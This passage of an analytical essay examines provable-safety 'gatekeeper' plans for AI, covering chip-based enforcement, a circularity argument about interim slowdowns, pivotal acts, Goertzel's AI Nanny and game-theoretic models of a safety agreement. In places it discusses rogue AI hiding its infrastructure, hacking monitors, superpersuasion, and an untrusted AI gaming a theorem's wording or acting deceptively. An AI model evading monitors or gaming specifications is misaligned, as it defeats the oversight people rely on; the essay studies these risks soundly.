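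The people who run AI therefore don't need to consent, but governments must compel chipmakers to comply. The arrangement still depends on fear of the courts, though now it is the chip's manufacturer who must fear them rather than its user. Companies in a country that doesn't pass the law could still make chips without a checker.

Tegmark and Omohundro give no date for this law, but they give first priority to nuclear weapons and biohazard laboratories, followed by the GPUs that run AGI, the factories that make them and their supply chains. They write that control of the chip sector "can be used to limit the rate of advancement of frontier AGI", which is a direct claim that provable technology could enforce a slowdown.

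Their view of politics makes the claim harder to rely on. They see little sign that regulation will withstand competitive pressure and prevent AGI, and they write that normal political or corporate processes can't stop malicious use of open models. Yet a worldwide mandate on chip makers would have to come from such processes. The hardware might work very well once installed, but it wouldn't help get the law passed. Chips sold before the law took effect would also still run any program.

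Enforcement may have to cover a very large number of devices. In a comment on Ammann's 2025 essay, Omohundro wrote that the problem would be simpler if powerful AI needed trillion-dollar data centres, which governments can regulate. He pointed to the Chinese company DeepSeek's R1 model and Microsoft's work on small mathematical models as signs that AI running on a phone might cause harm. If so, a mandate covering only large data centres would leave a serious gap.

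In the discussion under Dickson's post, Omohundro wrote that his designs for a peaceful end state require all AIs to operate under "a single proven infrastructure", and that he thought the time before then carried the highest risk. Another commenter objected that an unaligned AGI could build its own infrastructure underground or off the planet. Omohundro agreed that a hidden AI was potentially a huge problem. He suggested sensors that provably transmit nothing unless they detect a specified situation, which countries might accept from each other under a treaty. So even the plan with the most automatic enforcement relies on treaties to deal with a hidden AI, and Omohundro added that he didn't yet understand the dynamics very well.

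### Whether a guarantee can reach the physical world

Defending people against rogue AI requires guarantees about events outside computers, which Dickson argues are out of reach in the near term. He says mathematical proofs apply to systems of symbols, not to the physical world. Engineers on the Perseverance mission to Mars used formal verification to rule out design errors in the lander's onboard computing, but they had no proof that the landing would succeed, or even that a transistor would not fail. In one analysis that Dickson cites, programming failures account for about a fifth of the risk in Mars missions, so perfect programs would still leave about four-fifths of it. Driverless cars still have no formal guarantee that they won't crash, despite heavy investment.

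Biology is harder still. Dickson argues that the only way to predict precisely what a new virus will do to someone is to simulate the virus and the person's whole body, about 36 trillion cells, over several years. He describes a 2022 simulation, perhaps the most advanced of its time, that covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. Simulating a whole body would also require detailed measurements of a real one. Google researchers who mapped a cubic millimetre of human brain produced 1.4 petabytes of data.

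Ammann answers that a safety guarantee needs a sound overapproximation rather than a precise prediction. This is her term for a model that may be vague but never rules out something that can really happen. For example, a model that puts a temperature below 50 can be correct without anyone knowing the exact figure.

Ammann would test whether a virus can get into a human cell at all. The test would compare each protein that the virus codes for with each protein on the surface of human cells, and model their interaction within a patch of membrane about 100 nanometres in radius. If no viral protein can bring about entry, the virus can't infect anybody. The test is cautious, so it would also reject some helpful gene therapies. She imagines combining it with a library of antibodies, a ban on making fragments that no antibody can neutralise, and widespread monitoring for threats. She acknowledges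 that all this is too hard for current capabilities.

This is a good answer to the claim that a guarantee needs a simulated body, but it doesn't cover all of the original worry. Dickson points out that a dangerous sequence could also do harm if someone inserted it directly into human DNA, and a test for viral entry doesn't address that. Omohundro would avoid most of the biology by letting synthesisers make only sequences on a list approved by a biosafety board. A machine can check a list reliably, but the board still has to judge what is safe, and researchers would have to wait for its approval before making anything new.

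Dickson also accuses the approach's supporters of promising failure rates of zero. That accusation was unfair because, as Martinez Suñe replied, a specification can allow a stated probability of harm. But a small probability is less reassuring against an adversary, who can try again, so a defence needs to limit the chance that any of the attempts succeeds. If each attempt to misuse a synthesiser has a 1% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of a hundred succeeds is about 63%.

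Young argues in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* that trying to make AI safe by specifying correct behaviour faces theoretical barriers as well as practical ones. In ongoing work, Young proves that even simplified forms of semantic self-verification are NP-complete. Nobody knows a method that solves every large problem of this type quickly, but a proposed solution is quick to check. Gatekeeper plans already separate finding a solution from checking it, so the result alone does not defeat them. It is still a reason to expect that the search will sometimes fail.

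Ammann herself states the more serious limit. Like Dalrymple when he chose early applications, she prefers well-understood fields without chaotic dynamics. She does not recommend the approach for chatbots or for problems that depend on what individual people do. She also intends it for AI that cannot yet discover and exploit new physics by pure computation.

This restriction is sensible for a single deployment, where the operator can choose a suitable field, but a rogue AI chooses its own method of attack. Superpersuasion and the gradual purchase of the economy, both on Dalrymple's list, work through human decisions, where the guarantees are weakest. In reply to Ammann, Hatfield-Dodds made the related complaint that supporters describe closed, well-understood domains when they discuss feasibility, but argue for the approach's importance by saying that current or near-future AI needs rigorous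 guarantees. Ammann's own claims are more careful, and she says the approach is no panacea, but the complaint applies to the hope of a general defence against rogue AI.

The case for defence is much better in software. A commenter under Dickson's post who strongly supports proof-carrying code argued that proving a program resists attack is mostly a matter of specifying how it should behave, and that present methods could plausibly be extended to do this. Proving that a program poses no threat to anything else is far harder, the commenter said, because the proof would have to anticipate cases such as a series of ordinary requests triggering an unknown bug in an old database server somewhere on the internet.

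If the commenter is right, hardening targets makes more sense than certifying that every AI is harmless. There is evidence that hardening can work. Ammann notes that in the DARPA project, verified components such as the seL4 microkernel (the small core of an operating system) withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter.

Hatfield-Dodds would welcome better software security but doesn't regard it as an AI safety agenda in itself. Others in the discussion replied that the two are connected, because AI laboratories are nowhere near able to stop a determined state from stealing their models. Theft can also undo much of the benefit of a slowdown, because a thief can keep developing a model after the laboratory that built it has agreed to stop.

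### Enforcer, tool or incentive

Tegmark and Omohundro are the clearest in making verified technology an enforcer, which in their plan is a chip. The chip needs no model of the world to cap the number of operations, but it needs a very good one to enforce a rule that an AI must never invent a bioweapon.

Dalrymple's Open Agency Architecture has nearly the same role, because a coalition would use the finished system to prevent catastrophe from AI built by others. He left open whether that would involve stopping them from building it. Kolly and Segerie looked to global coordination among governments and companies for the halt during construction.

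In his 2024 thesis, the gatekeeper is mainly a tool for helping rivals verify an agreement, through certificates, and an incentive to join one, through the profits from certified AI. Defence, aimed at making attacks fail, is a later application. The version Ammann defended in 2025 is also a tool, meant to contain powerful AI and help parties who already want to coordinate.

Ammann's 2026 thesis goes further in this direction by making high-impact cybersecurity the main application for ARIA's tools. If the programme succeeds, a developer who ignores every limit on AI will find software harder to attack, but the programme will not stop that developer's next training run.

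## When the two needs form a circle

The plans want developers to slow down while the gatekeeper is unfinished, and several of them want the gatekeeper to enforce limits on developers. Whether the two needs conflict depends on an assumption that the plans mostly leave unstated. Nobody seems to have published the charge of circularity as a complete argument, but its parts appear separately in what the plans' own writers say. Put together, they make four premises:

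1. Somebody could build dangerous AI before the gatekeeper is ready.
2. During that interval, only a slowdown can reliably prevent a catastrophe.
3. A slowdown holds only while something enforces it.
4. Only a finished gatekeeper can enforce a slowdown.

Let D be the date when dangerous AI becomes possible and G the date when the gatekeeper works. Pick any moment t between the two, and suppose the world is safe at t, in the sense that something reliably prevents catastrophe. By the second premise a slowdown is in force at t. By the third, something is enforcing it, and by the fourth that something is a finished gatekeeper. But t comes before G, so the gatekeeper isn't finished. In symbols, for D ≤ t < G:

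Safe(t) → Slowdown(t) → Enforced(t) → t ≥ G

The world is therefore never safe during the interval, which exists by the first premise. This doesn't prove a catastrophe will happen, since people might be lucky for several years. But it contradicts the plans' aim of getting everyone through the interval by design.

The first three premises are not a problem without the fourth. If inspectors enforce a treaty from D to G and then hand over to the gatekeeper, all three premises are true and the world is safe throughout.

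The argument needs its other premises just as much. If the gatekeeper comes first, there is no gap. If better defences could make the results of dangerous AI survivable, the world could be safe without a slowdown. The third premise fails if developers hold back because it suits them. Dalrymple's early post relied partly on this. One of its hypotheses is that verification becomes feasible "soon enough" for a strong coalition to gain by switching to it. Members who gain by switching need no policing, although developers outside the coalition still might.

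### What the fourth premise has to mean

The plans give the fourth premise less support than one might expect. Tegmark and Omohundro come closest to supporting it, because they doubt that ordinary politics can prevent AGI and propose proof-checking chips as a way to slow it. But even if chips could enforce a limit, they might not be the only way to do so. Kolly and Segerie rely on global coordination for the halt during construction, which in effect denies the premise.

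The argument also works only if "enforce" means the same thing throughout. The third premise is plausible if enforcement means enough pressure to keep a few large companies to a deal for some years. The fourth is plausible only if it means stopping every developer, including hidden and hostile ones. Inspections might keep the companies to the deal without stopping every developer, and then the two premises could not be combined.

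Someone who presses the charge can reply that the first kind of enforcement turns into the second over time. Suppose that training a dangerous model costs $10 billion when it first becomes possible, and that the cost halves every year. After six years it is about $156 million, which far more organisations can afford. A treaty among a handful of companies might be enough at the start of the gap but far from enough by the end. A longer gap therefore makes enforcement harder in two ways, because restraint has to last longer and cover more people.

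### A gap of six years

Suppose dangerous AI becomes possible in two years and the gatekeeper will be ready in eight, leaving an enforcement gap of six years. These illustrative numbers make it easier to compare the three ways of closing the gap: building faster, restraining developers by other means, or letting early versions of the gatekeeper take over part of the work.

Suppose also that restraint by other means, such as a treaty, has a 10% chance of collapsing each year, independently of the other years.

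| Case | Gatekeeper ready | Years that other restraint must hold | Chance that it holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | Year 8 | 6 | 53% |
| Builders work twice as fast | Year 4 | 2 | 81% |
| An early version takes over enforcement in year 5 | Year 8 | 3 | 73% |

Building faster closes the gap completely only if the builders finish in a quarter of the planned time. Otherwise it shortens the period that the treaty has to cover. An early version has the same effect if it can take over before the whole system is finished. The table makes the large assumption that it can, and also assumes that it never fails between years 5 and 8.

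The treaty must also be working by year 2, when the danger starts. If governments need three years to negotiate it and set up inspections, a year of danger passes with neither a treaty nor a gatekeeper. A plan that gives only the gatekeeper's completion date omits this more urgent deadline.

The dates also depend on each other. Suppose the builders need AI systems that would normally arrive in year 4. If a slowdown freezes every developer at the level of year 2, those systems never arrive and neither does the gatekeeper. So a uniform freeze could block the plan even if it were perfectly enforced. The builders would need an exemption, and everyone else would have to believe that they weren't using it to get ahead.

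The slowdown also would not end on schedule if the technical work failed. Dalrymple argued that if any of his hypotheses is false, this would come to light before deployment, so the attempt would be "a flop rather than a catastrophe". Kolly and Segerie similarly count it in the plan's favour that its failure would not destroy the world through an AI race. That is an advantage over a plan that deploys a powerful system and hopes it is safe. But if the builders discover in year 7 that their proofs don't scale, the treaty will have been in force for five years with nothing to replace it. Its members would have to extend it without knowing for how long, or let it lapse when dangerous AI is cheaper than before.

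### Circles and bootstraps

Many useful things seem to need themselves before they can exist. A compiler translates code written by people into instructions that a computer can run. Programmers often write the compiler for a language in that same language, so they need a compiler for the language to translate the new one before they can run it.

Programmers escape this circle by first writing a crude translator that handles just enough of the new language. They write it in a different language or directly in machine instructions. That translator turns a better compiler, written in the new language, into a working program, which can then translate its own successors. This process, called bootstrapping, works because each later version depends on an earlier one and the first depends on none of them.

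The circle is vicious if building the complete gatekeeper requires a slowdown that only the complete gatekeeper can enforce, because no earlier version can get the work started. The dependence is an ordinary bootstrap if a treaty protects the builders until they have a modest verification tool, and that tool helps the treaty last until they have a better one.

A gatekeeper bootstrap can work only if its first stage comes from outside the series and is in place by D, and each stage holds for at least as long as the next takes to build. If a treaty can hold for three years and the first verified tool takes four to build, the series breaks at the end of the third year, however good the later stages would have been.

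The second condition makes the compiler an imperfect comparison. A compiler project has no deadline, a bad first version only wastes the programmers' time, and nobody is trying to defeat it. A partial compiler is also useful for the part of the language it covers, while a partial limit on AI may send developers to whatever it doesn't cover. For example, if a verified chip enforces the limit on one type of processor, a determined developer can buy another type.

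The plans themselves include at least one candidate for an early stage. In the annex to Kolly and Segerie's post, Dalrymple suggests that early versions of his system could help people allocate the money, time and computing power that go into AI research. The software would help them build a simple shared model of the situation, less crude than "slowing down seems good", and then search for bargains that leave nobody worse off. He concludes that the system could do "some of the governance of AI R&D".

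An early tool of this kind would need no model of chemistry and no control over anyone's hardware, so it is a plausible first stage. But it would only help people reach an agreement, and it could not stop a company that decided to break one. The annex does not propose a first step for enforcement.

### How the circle applies to each job

The argument barely applies to a gatekeeper that controls one AI system in one place. The power-grid operator can keep using the existing control room until the certified controller is ready. Waiting may cost money, but the project doesn't need anyone else to stop or slow down. A dangerous AI built elsewhere could still make the grid project irrelevant, as it could any other project.

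The circle applies in part to certificates that let rivals check each other's systems. A government may refuse to limit its companies unless it can verify that a rival's companies are doing the same. If only a mathematical certificate would satisfy it, the fourth premise is nearly true for that government. But somebody has to act when a certificate is missing, and a government willing to do that could also act on an inspector's report or a photograph of an undeclared data centre. Certificates would make cheating harder to hide and inspections less intrusive, so they might allow a stricter agreement. They could be added after other means of enforcement are in place.

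The circle applies most strongly to defence against rogue AI, because that defence is aimed at developers who never consented. The defending system also has to be far more capable than a controller for one grid, which makes G later, and its builders may need models close to AGI, which would put the build in the most dangerous years. If people want such a defender because laws and treaties cannot stop a determined developer, that is also a reason not to rely on them while the defender is being built.

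A supporter of the plan can still answer that six years is different from forever, and that treaties that eventually fail might hold long enough. This is a good answer if the gap is short, but a worldwide defender has the longest gap of the three. The answer works better for defences that people can install piece by piece, such as hardened software, than for a single system that protects nobody until it is complete.

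### The AI Nanny

The problem is older than the provable-safety plans. In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011), the AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed a system somewhat more intelligent than people that would keep the world safe for about 200 years. It would have access to worldwide surveillance and control a huge number of robots. Its goals would include preventing technologies that threatened its work and handing over to a more intelligent AI when its time was up. Meanwhile, people would work out how to create vastly more powerful AI safely.

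Goertzel wanted the nanny because he doubted that anything else could enforce restraint, which is very nearly the fourth premise. The inventor Ray Kurzweil had suggested that societies give up selected dangerous technologies. Goertzel said he was sceptical that this could work without some form of nanny, because regulators are slow and each advance lets people do more damage with less money and skill. He also expected China and Russia to treat it as an opportunity if the United States stopped developing AI.

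A reader commenting on the essay supplied something like the first, writing that somebody else would be building an AGI while the nanny's builders were still working out how to make it, and that several competing systems might appear at about the same time. Together, the essay and the comment contain most of the circle, though neither connects the parts.

Goertzel avoids the contradiction because he never asks for a slowdown before the nanny exists. His plan instead requires the nanny's builders to win an unrestrained race, and his case that they can is weak. He assumes, among other things, that a nanny is much easier to build than an AI that will keep good values while making itself vastly more intelligent. That may be true, but the nanny's competitor is a plain AGI whose developer has skipped the safety work. Goertzel divides the task into building an AGI slightly above human level and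 then turning it into a nanny. A careless developer can stop after the first step, so if the second takes n years, the nanny's builders need a lead of at least n years. They also have to connect the surveillance systems and robots.

The conversion may be long. According to the wiki entry *Nanny AI*, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon thought a safe nanny would require solving most, if not all, of the problems involved in building a "Friendly" AI, one that reliably acts in humanity's interest. Goertzel disagreed. He thought the conversion would probably not be much of a problem in a design with explicitly written goals, but might be a serious one if people built the AGI by closely copying the brain.

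Goertzel's reply to an objection drawn from Omohundro, who later co-wrote "Provably safe systems", has a similar weakness. Omohundro had argued that almost any goal-directed AI would tend to seek resources and power. Goertzel answered that this applies to an AI competing with others of roughly equal strength, and that the nanny would have no equals unless somebody got past its defences. That describes the nanny after it has taken charge. Before then it might have several equals, and that is when its builders would need the reassurance.

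Goertzel saw two ways to install a nanny. One party could do it without asking everyone else, or the most powerful governments could cooperate much more closely than they do now. He expected cooperation to become easier once leaders understood the risks. But governments that could agree to put the world's surveillance and robots under one machine's control could presumably also agree to inspect each other's data centres, which is a much smaller commitment. If so, governments that cooperated closely enough to install a nanny would have less need of it as an enforcer.

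The same difficulty appears in Goertzel's 2012 journal article, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*. It starts from the philosopher David Chalmers's suggestion that if vastly superhuman AI fails to appear in the next few centuries, the most likely reason is that people, or human-level AIs, will have abandoned the effort. Goertzel proposes deliberately building a nanny as one way this could happen. But if humanity deliberately chose a nanny, it would already have a strong wish to hold back, and could act on some of that wish before the nanny was ready.

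### Pivotal acts

The other way to install a nanny is without asking, an idea long debated under the name "pivotal acts". A pivotal act is a single large intervention that moves humanity off a dangerous path. In the version relevant to the circle, the first team to build a safe AGI uses it to shut down every other AGI project by force. Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, criticised the idea in *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022). He had in mind methods such as hacking competitors, sending tiny robots to destroy their hardware, and threatening them until they stopped.

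Critch breaks the case for such an act into three steps. The first is that unaligned AGI could cause human extinction. The second is that if the first team to build a safe AGI allows other projects to continue, one of them will probably build an unsafe one. The third concludes that the first team should use its AGI to destroy the others' hardware. Critch accepts the first step, and he accepts the second if it is reworded so that "the world" allows the other projects to continue. He rejects the conclusion because the team doesn't have to do the enforcing itself. Long before it has an AGI, the team can show surprising capabilities to influential outsiders who had doubted them, and those outsiders can help bring in regulation.

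This is a denial of the fourth premise, in a setting where the AI is already finished. Critch thinks humanity should develop hardware-destroying technology for emergencies, but that AGI companies should not plan to do so.

He adds a problem that the bare argument leaves out. A company that intends to shut down its rivals frightens them, even if it never acts. The rivals will probably find out, because people leave companies and talk, and they then have a reason to race harder and take more risks. If fear of a future enforcer brought dangerous AI forward from year 2 to year 1 in the timeline above, the gap would grow from six years to seven. Advertising a gatekeeper as a weapon against everyone else's AI could therefore lengthen the period it is supposed to end.

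This concern partly applies to Dalrymple's early plan. Kolly and Segerie wrote that the people represented in it would choose a "pivotal process" for the AI to carry out, such as nanobots everywhere or a very persuasive chatbot. One of the two later called the plan the only one that could produce an AI capable of a true pivotal act in a somewhat ethical and democratic way. A broad coalition is less alarming than one company and addresses many of Critch's complaints about what such a mission does to a laboratory's staff and partners, but a country outside the coalition may be just as frightened.

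Several replies to Critch doubted that outsiders would do the job. One commenter pointed out that people who favour pivotal acts mostly expect governments not to care enough, so telling them that this is the UN's job gives them nothing to do. Another thought that many supporters give pivotal acts a low chance of success and regulation an even lower one. Their main disagreement with Critch is therefore about what institutions will do, which his list of bad consequences can't settle. Since he wrote in 2022, companies have had many more capabilities to show to governments. This partly tests his route, but only by showing whether evidence gets attention, and a six-year limit on AI requires much more than that.

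Another reply challenged the circle's second premise. The commenter asked why the first general AI, if safe, couldn't protect people while other projects continue, for example by producing vaccines quickly, deterring attacks and helping rivals strike bargains. In the discussion that followed, the commenter agreed that attack is often easier than defence, and added that safety work takes time and money, so a careful project that starts in the lead may lose it.

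#### Weak acts and early versions

In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022), Critch quotes an argument by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, that bears on any attempt to close the gap with early versions. Yudkowsky says nobody has named a "pivotal weak act" and none exists. Such an act would need an AI weak enough to be safe for that reason, yet strong enough to prevent every other AGI from destroying the world a year later. It would also have to be impossible today, or people could do it without waiting for AI.

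An early gatekeeper that could enforce a worldwide slowdown would be a weak act of this kind, and if Yudkowsky is right, no such act exists. In principle, his argument doesn't apply to the finished gatekeeper, which can be strong because its safety is supposed to come from a proof. An early version has only part of the proof, so it has to be kept safe mostly by limiting what it can do. On this view, the third way of closing the gap can't work alone.

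The argument is weaker against an early version that doesn't have to stop everyone. For instance, a verified meter on a chip could help two governments keep a deal they already want, even if it couldn't stop a third that refuses. Yudkowsky's claim is about the power to prevent any other AGI from being built, and most agreements would begin with much less.

Critch took from the passage that no single actor should attempt the whole change. He proposed a pivotal process, in which many states and companies each carry out a part. His example is an "AI immune system" that combines a much more secure internet with a network of devices that can disable electronics with electromagnetic pulses wherever a rogue AI seems to be running. Building it would be a pivotal act if one institution did it alone, but he thought the work would be safer if states and companies designed the devices and installed them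 in their own territories, partly because they could proceed piece by piece without causing alarm.

Yudkowsky replied that this sounds mild only because it is vague. He asked who would run the devices, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what would happen to countries that refused. He said he used the phrase "burn all GPUs" to be frank that such measures are frightening. Critch's distributed version reduces the danger of one company acting alone, but someone still needs to be able to act inside a country that refuses.

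Another commenter argued that a very capable AI could probably hack the monitor, because software that can recognise a rogue AI in all its forms has to be complicated and needs frequent updates. Someone replied that engineers can make some systems practically unhackable, with fixed code, very limited inputs and redundant hardware. Both points seem right, and they favour narrow enforcement. A chip that only counts operations can have fixed code, unlike a detector that must decide whether a program is dangerous. A false alarm from such a detector would also destroy somebody's equipment, perhaps in another country.

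### Whether the gatekeeper already requires an aligned AGI

A commenter on Dalrymple's Open Agency post raised an objection that, if correct, would make the gap much longer. The commenter first restated part of the plan using a standard puzzle, in which an AI must put two strawberries, identical at the cellular but not the molecular level, on a plate and do nothing else of importance. The task is trivial but would take very advanced technology, so it tests whether people can direct a powerful AI at a narrow goal.

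If a world model covered everyday objects such as strawberries and plates, people could use it to state precisely that a given policy produces the strawberries and has no other large effect, with high probability in every possible world the model allows. An untrusted AI would then search for a policy and a proof that the statement is true of it. The hope is that any trick in a hostile policy would show up in at least one of those worlds, so the proof would fail.

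The commenter noted in passing some difficulties they called obvious. Finding such a policy "is essentially the task of building and aligning an AGI", since anything able to make the strawberries would probably be an AGI itself. An AI capable of finding the policy may also find one that satisfies the wording of the theorem but defeats its purpose. The commenter added that a theorem of this form would be well worth having even if proving it took an AGI that accepts correction.

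If the objection is right, people can't build the gatekeeper until they know how to build an aligned AGI. A slowdown would have to last until they had solved the problem that the gatekeeper was meant to let them avoid. An aligned AGI would also reduce the need for a gatekeeper, because it could help with defence directly.

Dalrymple had a partial answer in the same discussion. He argued that a model checker rules out bad behaviour from the whole network as long as the specification excludes it, whatever the cause, including a deceptive policy or one that has merely learned the wrong goal. So people don't need to understand the policy or shape its motives, which is most of what researchers usually mean by aligning an AI.

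He also answered an objection he expected from Nate Soares, an AI alignment researcher, that even in a system divided into separate services, some part must contain enough AGI to bring the whole alignment problem with it. Dalrymple agreed that the part that searches for a plan would have "enough AGI", but said the formal specification would keep it pointed at the right objective. He accepted that his approach avoids the central problem if that problem is to build a system to which humanity could happily defer forever. He called it a compromise, made because time was short and theory had not progressed far enough. Soares, quoted by Kolly and Segerie, was sceptical of the technical hopes but thought the plan might be feasible if they worked out, which he considered rare.

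Another participant in the discussion thought the central problem was to build a system that gains a great deal of understanding that people lack, enough to accomplish something impressive, without killing them. This is a more modest goal than building a system to defer to forever. On this view, drafting the world model is already dangerous. Dalrymple replied that the drafting would mostly consolidate science that people already have, and that new engineering would come later, in the search for a plan, when the checker would be in place.

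His reply is fairly convincing about alignment but much less so about time. If the checker is sound and the specification is good, the searching AI need not share anyone's values. But it still has to be clever enough to find a plan that ends the acute risk period, which by Dalrymple's own account requires ingenuity much faster than a human's. Once such an AI exists, other developers can probably build something similar and leave out the checker. The objection therefore leaves the first premise stronger than before, at least for a gatekeeper meant to defend the world. For a power grid, where the search needs to find a good controller but no new technology, it is weak.

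The searching AI is itself one of the dangerous systems, so its builders must contain it before the gatekeeper is finished. This is easier than restraining an outside developer, because the builders own the computers and can arrange for nothing to leave except a candidate plan and its proof. Whoever enforces the slowdown must still deal with outside developers who have equally capable AIs and no such arrangement.

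## Could an agreement to slow down hold without an enforcer?

The problem is circular only if a slowdown needs an enforcer to last. Dalrymple answers this most explicitly in the 2024 thesis for ARIA's programme, which describes players who keep to safe methods because they expect to do better that way. Certified systems would provide part of the reward, and no gatekeeper would have to compel the players.

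Dalrymple's "most aspirational theory of change" for the programme begins with scientists around the world agreeing on several claims. They would agree that there is a feasible way to do research and development that confines frontier AI to systems with quantitative safety guarantees. They would also agree that such systems could, in less than 15 years, defend humanity against rogue AI well enough to reduce the risk to an acceptable level, and that in the meantime they would earn more than 5% of the value that unconstrained AI could have produced. Dalrymple argued that this consensus would make a new cooperative Nash equilibrium available to the leading players. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices, one for each player, in which no player can do better by changing only their own.

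### Two players and two designs

Appendix B of the thesis contains the model behind this claim. Two players each choose once between safe design and mainstream design. Safe design means using superhuman AI only inside systems with quantitative guarantees until the acute risk period is over. One player then wins the race, and an accident may occur. An accident is worth 0 to both players, whoever won. Winning with a mainstream AI that behaves well is worth 1.

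Safe design has a price, because the players who choose it must wait for the full benefits of AI. Dalrymple puts the share of value they keep at:

α = α₀(1 − γᵀ) + γᵀ

T is the length of the wait in years, and α₀ is the fraction of unconstrained AI's returns that safe players earn during it. The discount factor γ is 1/1.0533, so a pound next year counts for about 5% less than a pound now. He used the US federal funds rate at the time, 5.33%, to reflect how owners of large amounts of capital value time.

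At the point he labels "Reality after a successful programme", the wait is 10 years and α₀ is 16.9%. With this discount factor, 59.5% of the value to be gained comes after the tenth year, and safe players receive all of it. The other 40.5% comes in the first ten years, and safe players receive 16.9% of that, or about 7 percentage points of the total. So α is about 66%.

The remaining parameters are guesses. A mainstream design has a 50% chance of an accident, and a safe design has a 0.6% chance. Players who choose the same design are equally likely to win, but a safe player has a 5% chance of winning against a mainstream rival. Losing to a mainstream AI that behaves well is worth 0.1. Losing to a safe design is worth at least 99% as much as winning with one, because Dalrymple defines safe design as a shared, multilateral project.

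The four payoffs follow from these numbers:

- If both players choose safe, each gets α, less a tiny amount for the 0.6% accident risk and the 1% that the loser may give up. This comes to 0.66.
- If both choose mainstream, half the time there is an accident and nobody gets anything. Otherwise a player gets 1 or 0.1 with equal probability, an average of 0.55. Half of that is 0.275, which the thesis rounds to 0.28.
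- A player who chooses mainstream against a safe rival wins 95% of the time and avoids an accident in half of those cases, which is worth 0.475. The 5% chance of losing to a shared safe design adds 0.03, for a total of 0.51.
- A player who chooses safe against a mainstream rival gets 0.03 from the 5% chance of winning. The other 95% of the time, the rival wins and there is a 50% chance of receiving 0.1, which adds 0.05. The total is 0.08.

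| | Rival chooses safe | Rival chooses mainstream |
|---|---|---|
| Player chooses safe | 0.66 | 0.08 |
| Player chooses mainstream | 0.51 | 0.28 |

### How much trust the safe choice needs

Game theorists call this pattern a stag hunt. Two hunters can catch a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone. In the standard version, from the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, each hunter gets 3 if both go for the stag and 1 if both go for hares. If they choose differently, the stag hunter gets 0 and the hare hunter gets 2. Each hunter does best by matching the other's choice, so it is stable for both to hunt the stag or for both to hunt hares.

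"All safe" and "all mainstream" are also stable in Dalrymple's game. A player's payoff falls from 0.66 to 0.51 if they switch to mainstream while their rival stays safe, and from 0.28 to 0.08 if they switch to safe while their rival stays mainstream. Both players prefer the all-safe outcome, but the payoffs alone don't ensure that they reach it.

The thesis does not say how sure a player must be of the other before safe design is the better bet, but its payoffs imply an answer. Let p be the probability that the rival chooses safe. Safe design is better when:

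0.66p + 0.08(1 − p) > 0.51p + 0.28(1 − p)

With unrounded payoffs, safe design is the better choice when p, the chance that the other player cooperates, is above about 57%. At 50%, mainstream is worth 0.39 and safe design 0.37, so two players who would both rather be safe will both race if each gives the other that chance.

Because the players have to decide before anyone knows how the programme turns out, their beliefs about the wait matter more than its true length. In a later version of the thesis, Dalrymple describes his chart of the game in words and distinguishes the perceived wait from the true one. He puts current perception at 30 years of research and 3% of the value, which he classes as deadlock, where the players don't even want to cooperate. After a successful programme, perception would move to 13 years and 6%, which is just inside the stag hunt. Entering those two numbers into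 his formulas gives a required confidence of about 87%, so even if the programme achieved everything he hoped for, each player would still need to be that sure the other would cooperate.

The two headline conditions are also looser than the model requires. If the wait is exactly 15 years and 5% of the value arrives along the way, a player facing a safe rival gets 0.48 by staying safe and 0.50 by defecting, so cooperation fails. With the same 5%, the wait has to be below about 14 years, which agrees with the boundary in the later version. With no income during the wait, the limit is about 13 years. The 5% therefore adds roughly one year to the limit, and the speed of the project matters far more. Income may still matter for reasons outside the model, such as whether a company can pay its staff for a decade.

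### When the stag hunt becomes a prisoner's dilemma

In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both cooperated. People who think a slowdown is hopeless usually have this game in mind. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) identify the claim that the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma as a central tenet of the case for racing, and reject it.

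Dalrymple's game turns into a prisoner's dilemma if mainstream AI is safer than he supposed. A lower accident risk raises the payoff for building mainstream AI against a safe rival and leaves the payoff for mutual safety unchanged. The two payoffs are equal at an accident risk of about 34%, a figure that follows from his formulas but does not appear in the thesis. Whatever the rival does, mainstream AI is the better choice below that risk, and safe design is the better choice above about 93%.

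The threshold is close to 1 − α because a player facing a safe rival can either take roughly 66% for certain or race and be almost sure to win, with some risk of an accident that leaves nothing. Racing is attractive when the accident risk is smaller than the 34% lost by waiting. Anything that increases the loss from waiting raises the threshold, and a higher discount rate does so very strongly. The thesis charts how the game changes with accident risk at a discount rate of 1%, which Dalrymple associates with the distant future, but it gives no crossing points. The table gives calculated crossing points for three rates, with the 10-year wait and the 16.9% unchanged.

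| Discount rate | Share of value kept by waiting | Prisoner's dilemma if accident risk is below | Confidence in the rival needed at 50% accident risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 92% | 8.9% | 32% |
| 5.33% | 66% | 34.4% | 57% |
| 10% | 49% | 51.6% | No confidence is enough |

A government that plans generations ahead might be at the top of this table. A company whose investors want a 10% return is at the bottom, where even a 50% chance of catastrophe does not make restraint worthwhile. So the same agreement could be stable between two patient states but not between the companies they regulate.

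The forum post *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* uses nuclear weapons to show how closely related the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt can be. Suppose that building weapons costs 1 and that a country which gets them first can take 2 from its rival. If only one country builds, it gains 1 and its rival loses 2. If both build, both lose 1, so the choice to build is a prisoner's dilemma. Using the weapons under mutually assured destruction is, given a few assumptions, a stag hunt, since neither side wants to fire first if the other will hold back. AI resembles this stag hunt only to the extent that developers believe an accident would ruin them too.

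### What enforcement would have to do in each game

Interim enforcement means whatever makes actors keep to a slowdown before a gatekeeper can enforce it. In the stag hunt, neither player wants to cheat on a partner who is keeping the deal, so interim enforcement mainly has to assure each player that the other is keeping it. Inspectors with no power to punish could be enough if they raised each side's confidence in the other's compliance from 50% to 60%.

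Early warning also helps. A player who learns early enough that the rival has defected can return to mainstream development and recover some ground. If that raised the payoff for cooperating with a defector from 0.08 to 0.15, the confidence a player needs that the rival will cooperate would fall from 57% to about 46%.

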